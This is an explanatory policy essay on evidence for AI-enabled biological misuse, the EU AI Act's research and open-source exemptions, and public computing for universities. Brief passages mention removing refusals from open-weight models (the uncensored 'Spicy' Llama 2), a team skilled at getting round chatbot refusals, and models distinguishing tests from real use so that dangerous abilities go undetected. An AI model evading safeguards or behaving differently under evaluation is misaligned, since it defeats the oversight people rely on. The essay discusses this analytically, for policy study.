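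Gopal and colleagues wrote that Spicy could guide a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes, if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. A commenter in the forum discussion *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant* pointed out that a person who can do that already knows a good deal about the subject. The participants mostly couldn't, and they lost considerable time to invented facts and references.

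### Authors with a stake in the result

1a3orn's harshest charge was that, without a control group, no result of the MIT studies would have led the researchers to report that open models were harmless. The researchers also proposed policies in the same papers. 1a3orn suspected that the studies were meant to give policy papers something to cite, and noted that the foundation Open Philanthropy had funded both much of the research and several of the groups citing it.

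The criticism of the design is much better supported than the suspicion about motives. Critics in the essay's comments pointed out that Seger and colleagues had explicitly said they did not consider existing models too risky to publish. 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but thought the paper moved between the two by discussing risks from distant models and then recommending policies that would begin soon.

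An employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where several of the MIT authors also worked, offered another explanation for the thin evidence. Researchers may have reasons for their concern that they can't publish, because a convincing demonstration could help an attacker. The employee admitted that this secrecy makes errors harder to catch. 1a3orn replied that people who want laws based on secret information should be especially careful with the evidence they do show. Outsiders can't check the secret information, and a legislature can't be expected to take it on trust.

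Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, at Princeton, and Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, at Stanford, were among the academics who criticized the design on grounds similar to those of 1a3orn, who is not known as an academic. They did not accuse anyone of bad faith.

### The controlled studies of 2024

Two studies published in January 2024 made the missing comparison. In the first, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 12 teams of three researchers to plan a biological attack, each in one of four fictional scenarios. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and two also had a language model, called A or B. Eight experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

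| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

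Each score in the table comes from a single team, and the teams differed a lot. Mouton and colleagues thought that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. An extra team, skilled at getting round chatbots' refusals, produced the highest-scoring plan, but mainly by reading published papers. Fewer experts scored that plan, and they did not formally discuss it as they did the others. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the average gap would have needed to be about one point to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

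The models were also from the summer of 2023 and still had their safeguards. Model A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. An attacker with open weights could remove most such refusals, so the study is weaker evidence about open-weight models than about chatbots with safeguards.

OpenAI ran the second study with 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Both groups did tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of answers, too small to be conclusive. A forum post announced the result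 under the title *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, although an inconclusive increase does not show that there was no effect.

Kapoor and colleagues were also a little imprecise here. They wrote in a footnote that the two studies had found that language models do "not significantly increase" access to the necessary information. This is accurate in the statistical sense of "significantly", but many readers would take it to mean that the increase was small. They had asked for careful evidence from those who claimed that open models were dangerous, and the same standard applies to evidence of safety.

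### Knowledge and laboratory skill

Someone with a good plan for a weapon would still have to build it. 1a3orn compared the problem to building an atomic bomb, where the main obstacle is getting refined uranium, not learning the physics. If biology is similar, a model that answers every question might make little difference. Kapoor and colleagues likewise suggested that access to information might not be a major barrier, and that governments might do better to intervene at a later stage. Mouton and colleagues cited a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years used a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero.

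None of the studies discussed so far asked anyone to do laboratory work. The largest study that did is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the separate filters that normally block dangerous requests.

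Participants worked alone on harmless versions of tasks involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three of the trial's core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Biology specialists and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 27% and 12%. Both trial groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells, and the models often gave wrong answers when participants needed specific DNA sequences.

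This is the best support so far for the view that critics, most of them academics, took in 2023 and 2024. The models did very well on written biology tests, but novices who had access to them could rarely complete the work. The results only partly vindicate the critics, because more than half of the internet-only group succeeded in growing cells, a task that specialists had thought would need hands-on teaching. Some practical skills are evidently easier to learn than the critics assumed.

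There were also signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they designed an analysis that combined all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, a considerable help.

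### How a null result can mislead

A study's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for a power of 90%, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, which reduced the study's power.

Suppose that AI really doubles a novice's odds of success. The chance that a trial of this size would detect it can be worked out roughly as follows:

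1. In the internet group, 6.6% succeeded, so the odds of success were 0.066 / 0.934 ≈ 0.070.
2. Doubling the odds gives 0.141, which is a success rate of 0.141 / 1.141 ≈ 12.3%. The true difference between the groups is then about 5.8 percentage points.
3. The measured difference would vary by chance from one trial to the next. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is √(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.123 × 0.877 / 77), or about 4.7 points.
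4. To be significant at the usual 5% level, in a test that looks only for a benefit, the measured difference must be at least 1.645 × 4.7 ≈ 7.7 points.
5. That is about 0.4 standard errors more than the true difference. Chance pushes the measured difference that high only about a third of the time.

The trial would therefore miss a real doubling of the odds about two times in three. Hong and colleagues similarly estimate the power at 36%. For a tripling it is 73%, so the trial could well have missed that too. The test they used was stricter than the one above. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 to show a significant benefit.

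A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling would need about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. This doesn't suggest that AI did double the odds. The AI group had fewer successes than the internet group, and the result is consistent with no benefit as well as a large one. But the trial was too small for the 5.2% and 6.6% to prove that AI gives novices no help.

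### Newer models and stronger safeguards

Supporters of restrictions also object that the null results go out of date. RAND tested models from 2023. Hong and colleagues used the best models of mid-2025 and warned that their results might not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. They expected novices to get better at using AI and thought tools built around the models could also change the result. Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that he expects people to send biology questions to AI agents, which will run specialised biological software for them and explain the results.

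Much of that specialised software is already open-source, according to Transformer. University laboratories make such tools, so a rule aimed at the tools could affect academics more directly than SB 1047 would have.

The age of the 2025 trial also makes it more relevant to open weights in one respect. It tested only closed models, but open-weight models have since had more than a year to catch up, far longer than their usual lag. People can probably now download models that are at least as capable in general as those the novices used, though perhaps not in biology if their developers filtered the training data. The trial is mildly reassuring about models at that level, but it is little help in judging a model released this autumn.

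Safety advocates can also point to the safeguards that several companies added to new models in 2025, when their tests could not rule out this danger. The companies presumably had a reason to accept the expense and inconvenience. But failing to rule out a danger is different from finding one, and Hong and colleagues' results suggest that written tests can overstate how useful a model is in a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that tests can also miss dangerous abilities, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

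A regulator would learn most about open weights from a study comparing three groups: people using an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards, people using a closed model with its safeguards intact, and people using only the internet. No study described here makes that comparison. At the success rates in the 2025 trial, such a study would need about 1,300 novices to detect a doubling of the odds between any two groups. Researchers could use fewer if they measured how far each person got instead of counting only those who finished.

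## Research and open-source exemptions in the EU AI Act

European negotiators agreed on the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, a month before RAND and OpenAI published the first controlled misuse studies. The Act requires developers to document, test and disclose, but does not ban them from publishing model weights. It exempts much research and open-source work from these requirements. Academics had spent much of 2023 asking for such exemptions.

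### The campaign of 2023

The European Commission's original draft covered only high-risk AI systems, so a university could publish a model without much concern. In December 2022 the Council, where national governments vote, extended many of the high-risk rules to "general purpose" AI. The European Parliament then wrote separate rules for "foundation models", large models that other people adapt to many tasks. Open Future, a digital policy group, pointed out in *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023) that neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's treated open-source AI as a distinct category.

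LAION, a German non-profit that publishes very large training datasets, wrote *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* and announced it on 28 April 2023 in *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe*. Twenty of the 27 people who signed in support did so as professors. They included Jürgen Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter, who invented a once-dominant design for language processing, and Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, and an association of more than 400 German AI companies also backed the letter. Academics were much more prominent in this letter than in the later one against SB 1047.

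The signatories asked Parliament to exempt open models, where appropriate, from rules meant for closed services. They wanted the requirements for each model to match its actual risk, and they wanted public supercomputers for research. They also thought "general purpose AI" was too vague a category to put into law. They warned that poorly written rules would leave researchers dependent on a few companies, and Fei-Fei Li gave a similar warning the following year.

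Six organisations followed on 26 July with a more detailed joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They were Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future. Parliament's text exempted open-source components but not foundation models, and the six objected to four of the duties it gave their developers:

- running a quality management system, which takes legal and technical staff that volunteer projects lack
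- involving independent experts, which might mean paying auditors
- measuring energy use, which only the owner of the computers can do accurately
- keeping documents for ten years, which is difficult for a group with no legal existence (EleutherAI had been one for almost three years)

The six asked for only a partial exemption. They accepted that every foundation model on the market should come with documentation, a risk assessment and information about its data. Heavier duties would apply only to models in commercial use or above a threshold set by a new AI Office. Someone could hold this position and still support SB 1047, as Lawrence Lessig, the founder of Creative Commons, later did.

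LAION's second letter, which it described in *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (September 2023), went further than the first. Its supporters included the nine members of the ELLIS board and Yann LeCun, who this time listed his job at Meta as well as his professorship. They wanted Europe to regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. Andrew Ng made the same argument about SB 1047.

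### What they got

| Request | Made in | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude AI made for research | Joint paper | Yes, if research is its only purpose |
| Let researchers test systems on the public | Joint paper | No |
| Lighter duties for open models | April letter, joint paper | Yes, unless the model poses "systemic risk" |
| Heavier duties above a threshold | Joint paper | Yes, normally above 10^25 operations |
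| Rethink the category "general purpose AI" | April letter | The category stayed, with a new definition |
| Regulate applications, not models | September letter | No |

The Council's text already contained a research exclusion, which the joint paper praised, so the campaign can't be credited with it. The campaign is more likely to have influenced the exemption for open models. Parliament had refused to exempt open foundation models in June, and the final text partly exempted them. But France, Germany and Italy were also pressing for lighter rules on these models that autumn, and nobody can say how much of the change was due to researchers.

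The Act is in one respect less strict than the joint paper proposed. The six organisations would have accepted a requirement for technical documentation for every foundation model on the market, but the Act does not require it for most open ones. It also does not subject those models to any of the four requirements the organisations had objected to.

### Research models and work before release

Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply to AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". According to Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, this exclusion is meant to respect freedom of science. It depends on the purpose of the work rather than who does it, so a company's laboratory can use it too.

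Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, even if the developer plans to sell the result. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The joint paper therefore raised concerns about public demonstrations, having argued that letting outsiders try a system helps to find its faults.

Suppose a doctoral student trains a language model to study how children learn grammar. Article 2(8) applies while the student trains and tests it, and Article 2(6) probably continues to apply if the model is only ever used for research. Once the student uploads the weights for anyone to use, a company might build a product on them, which makes it harder to say that research is the model's only purpose.

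### Open systems and open models

Article 2(12) excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act. A system here means a usable product, such as a chatbot, that combines a model with other software. The exclusion does not apply if the system is high-risk, falls under one of the Act's bans, or is subject to transparency duties. A university that offers the public an open-source chatbot, for example, must still tell users that they are talking to a machine. The law firm Orrick, in *The EU AI Act* (2024), called the exclusion "surprisingly limited".

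Weights alone count as a model, not a system, so their publisher has to rely on Article 53 instead. Article 53(2) removes two of the four main duties for general-purpose models if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The table includes the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

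| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Open or closed model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them | No | No | Yes |
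| Report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

Systemic risk means, roughly, the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that a developer may contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Linux Foundation Europe, in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, warned developers that the open-source exemptions are "not blank cheques".

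A developer may publish the weights even of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, but it has to assess and reduce the risks first and keep doing so afterwards. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but if the weights are open, that would only stop further official downloads.

The European threshold is a tenth of California's, so it is much closer to the amount of computing a university could use. The lab with 300 H100 chips would have needed about 26 years to reach SB 1047's threshold, but could reach the European one in a little over two and a half. At the price implied by California's figures, the computing would cost about $10 million, which is too much for a professor but possible for a national research programme.

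### The Commission's guidelines

The Act left several of its terms vague, so in July 2025 the Commission published *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. They do not bind the courts, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The largest Olmicro model falls just short of that threshold. A model with seven billion parameters crosses it after about 2.4 trillion training tokens, which would cost around $100,000 at the same price. Universities can therefore quite easily make models that legally count as general-purpose.

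Developers lose the open-source exemption if they monetise the model. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025), this includes requiring payment for commercial use or collecting downloaders' personal data for purposes other than security. The licence must also be free of commercial restrictions. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so Llama models probably do not qualify.

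The Act puts its duties on the "provider", normally the organisation that developed the model. A person who modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional and limits the modifier's duties to the modification. For Llama 3.1 405B, the one-third threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, roughly 5,000 times what fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would take.

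The rule is stricter if the original developer has not disclosed its compute. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the substitutes: a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other. Suppose a university wants to teach a 14-billion-parameter model a new language, and nobody outside the company knows how much compute went into the original. The calculation is:

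3.3 × 10^22 operations ÷ (6 × 14 billion parameters) ≈ 400 billion tokens

That is far more text than ordinary fine-tuning uses, but a serious language project might need it, and the computing would cost only about $33,000. If the company disclosed that it had trained the model on 36 trillion tokens, the university could use about 30 times as much text before becoming a provider, so a developer's secrecy disadvantages those who build on its work. The added obligations are light, though, because a university that published the result under an open licence would need only a copyright policy and a summary of the data it had added.

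### Apertus, a university model under the Act

In September 2025 the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a family of fully open language models. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. Apertus is a good test of the rules because universities seldom train models this large.

1. **Is it a general-purpose model?** The standard estimate gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is 63 times the Commission's minimum, so it is.
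2. **Does the Act apply to a Swiss university?** It applies to providers anywhere that place models on the EU market. Apertus is free, but a free model can still count if its release is a commercial activity.
3. **Does a research exclusion apply?** Article 2(8) would have covered the work up to release. Article 2(6) is a poor fit afterwards, because the licence allows commercial use. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), also thanks Swisscom, a telecoms company.
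4. **Does it pose systemic risk?** At 63% of the 10^25 threshold, the Act does not presume so.
5. **Is it open enough?** The licence and the published weights meet the conditions of Article 53(2). The universities can skip the two documentation duties, and do not need a legal representative in the EU, as a closed foreign provider would.

If the Act applies, the universities need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The developers prepared for this by leaving out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, even when the request came after the data was collected. They also published far more about the data than the summary requires.

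Apertus would have taken a sixteenth of the compute needed to reach the threshold in California's bill, but it is close to the European threshold. A successor trained on the same text would cross it at about 111 billion parameters, and a model of the present size would cross it at about 24 trillion tokens. The universities would then have the same testing, security and incident-reporting duties as OpenAI, and the open-source exemption in Article 53(2) would no longer apply to them. Li feared that growing public investment would push academic models over a legal threshold, which was a remote prospect in California but is quite realistic in Europe.

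Someone who modified Apertus would become a provider only after training it on about five trillion more tokens, a third of the original amount.

### Too narrow for universities

The most common academic complaint is about publication. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that legislators promised not to interfere with science but overlooked how AI researchers work. Researchers routinely publish code and models alongside their papers, on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and may lose the exclusions that protected the research by doing so.

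Whether an academic who releases a model places it on the market under the EU AI Act depends on the phrase "commercial activity". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of such an activity, whether or not anyone pays. A professor who uploads a model with a paper can argue that this is scholarship, not commerce. That is probably right in most cases, but non-profit bodies can also engage in commercial activity under EU product law, and authorities decide case by case. The argument would be harder to defend for a model built with a corporate partner, or one that the professor's start-up also sells.

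Some academics publish model weights for non-commercial research only, often out of caution. Such a licence fails the openness test in Article 53(2), though it supports the claim under Article 2(6) that the model is purely for research. A permissive licence passes that test but weakens the research claim. Researchers have to guess which exemption a regulator would accept, and universities' lawyers are likely to ask for more paperwork than the Act requires.

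The paperwork is manageable for most projects. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* says that many of the required practices are already common among open-source developers. Hugging Face offers compliance tools, so it has some reason to be encouraging, but it also signed the 2023 joint paper, so it has little reason to play down a serious problem. The exemptions are unclear in places, but there is little sign so far that this makes ordinary academic work impossible.

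### Open in name

Other critics think the exemptions are too generous to companies. In 2024 Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University surveyed more than 45 generative AI systems. They found that many models advertised as open source were open-weight at best, and that developers often withheld information about training data. They warned that this "open-washing" would matter more under the AI Act because it treats open-source models differently.

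Llama 3.1 70B has the same number of parameters as Apertus and was trained on about as many tokens, but Meta has not released its training data. If Meta removed the commercial restrictions from the licence, the model would qualify for the same exemption as Apertus, since Article 53(2) requires weights and a little documentation but no data. Alibaba already publishes many Qwen models under a permissive licence without their training data. In its April letter, LAION described open-source models as coming with their data and training code, so the Act gives the exemption to more companies than LAION's definition would have.

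The objection is strong if the exemption is meant to reward transparency, because many researchers lack access to training data. It is weaker if the exemption is meant to keep models available, since a stricter definition might have given Alibaba less reason to offer Qwen in Europe. Even exempt companies must publish a summary of their training data, which is a partial compromise.

Safety advocates have a different reason to worry, which is that highly capable models can fall below the threshold. By the standard estimate, DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. R1 was among the most capable models of early 2025, yet the Act would not presume that it posed systemic risk. As training becomes more efficient, more such models will not be classified as posing systemic risk unless the Commission uses its power to designate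 them individually or change the threshold.

The modifier rule has a similar weakness. It protects professors well because it doesn't cover small modifications, but that also excludes harmful ones. Creating "Spicy", the uncensored Llama 2, cost about a 25,000th as much as training the original. A person who did the same to a much more capable model would be far below the one-third threshold and would not become its provider.

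### What applies in late 2026

Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the digital omnibus. The amendment did not change the research exclusions, the open-source exemptions or the 10^25 threshold. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, open-source systems in high-risk categories face few requirements beyond the bans and the transparency duties.

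Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply. The extension does not cover Apertus, which came out a month after the cutoff.

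The omnibus also added a ban that applies to open-source developers. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may release an AI system designed to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from them. A lab that publishes an image model with the code to run it may well be releasing an AI system under this ban, unless a research exclusion applies.

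Kapoor and colleagues had doubted that limiting the underlying models would stop such images. The ban avoids part of that problem, because developers are responsible only for images that people can get without "significant technical modification". According to the regulation's introduction, when people get round the safeguards, the corrections expected of a developer should take account of how it released the system, such as through an open-source release. A lab therefore has to build in reasonable protections before publishing, but need not guarantee that nobody will retrain the model to remove them.

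## Public computing for universities as a concession

LAION's signatories asked European legislators for public supercomputers as well as exemptions. The European programme for such machines has a budget of €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for a public computing cluster in California. Alongside its safety duties, SB 1047 proposed a similar resource for American academics, a state-backed cluster called CalCompute that researchers could use. Wiener included it months before professors objected to the bill for fear of losing access to companies' models, so it was not a response to their objections.

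### Why SB 1047 included CalCompute

Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's co-sponsors, campaigns on economic power and not mainly on AI safety. Its February 2024 press release, *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access*, was mostly about CalCompute. Its director, Teri Olle, argued that a handful of companies dominated AI and that people with good ideas could not afford the computers to pursue them. Wiener said the cluster would let start-ups, researchers and community groups help develop large AI systems.

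Legislative staff gave the same reason in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for an April hearing. They quoted a Washington Post report that Meta wanted 350,000 graphics processors, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. Industry had produced 32 significant machine-learning models in 2022, while academics had produced three. The staff also quoted Fei-Fei Li, who said that the public sector was "significantly lagging in resources and talent". They thus used Li's complaint to help justify CalCompute four months before she publicly opposed the bill.

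Safety was also a reason for the cluster. In an early draft, the California Legislature made research into the safe deployment of large models the cluster's primary focus. The final text had the broader aims of supporting research that benefits the public and widening access to computing.

CalCompute appears to have won over few of the bill's critics. Li's op-ed did not mention it, and University of California researchers signed their statement against the bill even though their university was the preferred host. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, praised CalCompute but still opposed the bill. The offer was also weak, because the clause would take effect only if the legislature funded it, and even then it required only a plan.

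SB 53 provides a better test. In April 2025, the bill contained only CalCompute and whistleblower protections, and California's *Senate Judiciary Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) recorded no timely opposition. By August it also required large developers to publish safety plans, and the Chamber of Progress was again opposed. Li had opposed the earlier bill, but according to the UC CalCompute Coalition's *Dr. Fei-Fei Li*, she co-signed a statement when Newsom signed SB 53, affirming that its principles matched the recommendations of a state working group she had helped lead. Both bills included CalCompute, so it can't explain why she responded to them differently.

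### A cluster without a budget

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) kept the plan for CalCompute almost unchanged. A 14-member consortium within the state's Government Operations Agency would design the cluster. Universities and national laboratories would get four seats, technology experts four, labour organisations three and public-interest groups three. SB 1047 had not fixed the number of academic seats. The consortium must try to place the cluster within the University of California and recommend how to pay for it and who may use it.

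The law also lets the university accept private donations for CalCompute. In 2024 comments that Senate staff quoted, the Future of Life Institute had warned that the most likely donors were the companies the bill would regulate. It wanted limits on donors' influence and a preference for public money.

So far there has been no public money for CalCompute. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that the agency expected to spend $2.5 million on the consortium and its report. The committee's staff could not say what the cluster would cost. In May 2026 state officials left CalCompute out of the budget, and the UC CalCompute Coalition still listed all 14 consortium seats as empty for lack of funds.

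An independent group then set up a consortium itself. Its director, Daniel Romo, says in StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) that the agency "gave us their blessing". The group includes researchers from seven California universities, some of them from Li's institute at Stanford. They are mapping the computers that California already has and expect to report by 1 January 2027, the deadline in SB 53. On Manifund, a site that raises money for charitable projects, a group has asked for donations to write the report the law calls for. None of this work obliges the legislature to build anything, and CalCompute still has no computers nearly three years after Wiener proposed it.

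California's universities have not waited for public computing. According to KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026), the University of California and the state's community colleges are discussing expanding their own alternatives to commercial AI while still using commercial providers.

StateScoop reports that in November 2026 the Government Operations Agency proposed funding CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees AI developers pay to independent verification organisations, which assess models for safety. Independent researchers would use the cluster to test advanced systems and their safeguards. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the agency also recommends requiring outside testing and giving the state power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model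 in an emergency.

Funding academic computing with the fees companies must pay for verification would tie it to safety duties much more closely than SB 1047 did. Universities might then have a reason to defend those duties, but they could also lose that money if a later legislature relaxed the rules and the fees stopped.

### The National AI Research Resource and Empire AI

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a federal programme that gives researchers computing time, data and software. GovExec (2026) reports that it began as a pilot in January 2024, with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but the National Science Foundation (NSF) is making the programme permanent. CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center* reports that the pilot reached more than 400 research teams in 2025,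 with support from 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners.

Congress commissioned a plan for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and Fei-Fei Li sat on the task force that wrote the plan. NAIRR was not a concession to critics of safety rules. President Biden's October 2023 executive order did address both public computing and safety rules, since it directed NSF to launch the NAIRR pilot and required companies to report their largest training runs. But after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the pilot continued without the reporting requirements.

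NAIRR is less permanent than it sounds. According to Bruch (2026), NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for it. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* says the award covers operations and coordination but not new infrastructure. Researchers will still depend on machines contributed by agencies and companies, which is close to the arrangement the Future of Life Institute warned California about.

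Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities, is better funded. The UC CalCompute Coalition puts its funding at $400 million and calls it the closest American equivalent to CalCompute. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed it in January 2024, more than a year before legislators introduced the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, so it too seems to be independent of safety legislation. California included CalCompute in two safety bills but has yet to fund it.

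### What public computers could train

The UC CalCompute Coalition gives the NAIRR pilot's capacity as 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 5,000 H100 chips. Suppose that training uses 40% of the chips' peak speed, as in the earlier example of a lab with 300 of them. The time a job takes is then:

operations needed ÷ (0.4 × 3.77 × 10^18 per second)

| Job | Operations | Time using the whole pilot |
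|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^21 | 27 minutes |
| Train the largest Olmicro model | 8.5 × 10^22 | 16 hours |
| Train the larger Apertus model | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7 weeks |
| Reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold | 10^25 | 11 weeks |
| Train Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Nearly 10 months |
| Reach the compute threshold in SB 1047 and SB 53 | 10^26 | 25 months |

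These times are optimistic. The machines belong to different providers, and researchers could not easily use them all to train one model. Everyone else would also have to stop work. If 400 teams divided the capacity equally, each would have about 12 chips and could perform roughly 1.2 × 10^23 operations in a year, slightly more than the largest Olmicro model needed. That is still about three times the four processors that a typical academic could use in 2024. (The teams did not all work at once, so a real project could get more.)

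If Meta's 350,000 processors were all H100s, they could perform 10^26 operations in a little over eight days, while the 68 at Stanford would need more than a century. That number of operations is only California's threshold for a "frontier" model, so the leading models of 2026 may have required far more.

The comparison is slightly more hopeful in dollars. At the price implied by SB 1047, $100 million for 10^26 operations, Empire AI's $400 million would pay for four training runs of that size. But the consortium also needs buildings and staff, and its members would be unlikely to spend a quarter of the budget on one model that might be out of date within a year. A public programme on this scale can support a great deal of research on small and medium-sized models, but it can't keep up with the frontier.

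### Would public money bring universities under the law?

Li argued that SB 1047 would cover academics if governments corrected the imbalance between public and private investment in AI. The bill's wording supports her argument, though she did not mention it, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) measured the cost of training at average market prices for cloud computing, whatever the developer actually paid. A university with free time on CalCompute, the cluster that the bill proposed, would have had to count that time at full price, which in principle could have made the university a developer under the bill.

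But better funding alone would not have made a university a developer. To become one, a university would have had to train a single model with more than $100 million of computing, or fine-tune an already covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. With no other users, a cluster the size of the NAIRR pilot would take two years to do the first and nearly eight months to do the second. Public clusters normally serve many projects, so a larger budget would probably have meant more projects of moderate size. The separate duties for operators of computing clusters were also unlikely to apply, since they began at about 26 times the pilot's capacity.

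Falling computing prices would also have helped universities. If the price had halved, a model trained with 10^26 operations would have cost $50 million, and SB 1047 would not have covered it. Whatever the price, a university that spent less than $10 million on computing for each of its models would not have counted as a developer.

Defenders of later laws can reply to Li that these laws exempt universities or apply only to big companies. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, did exclude accredited universities from its definition of a large developer when they were doing academic research. Safety advocates could object that published weights are equally easy to misuse whoever trained them.

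California's SB 53 is less generous than the reply suggests, because it has no exemption for universities and no threshold based on training cost. Anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model is a "frontier developer", and the heavier duties apply if that developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The definition isn't limited to companies, though legislators evidently had them in mind. Stanford takes in billions of dollars a year, so if it trained such a model, it would probably have the same duties as OpenAI, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A university with less revenue would mainly have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents.

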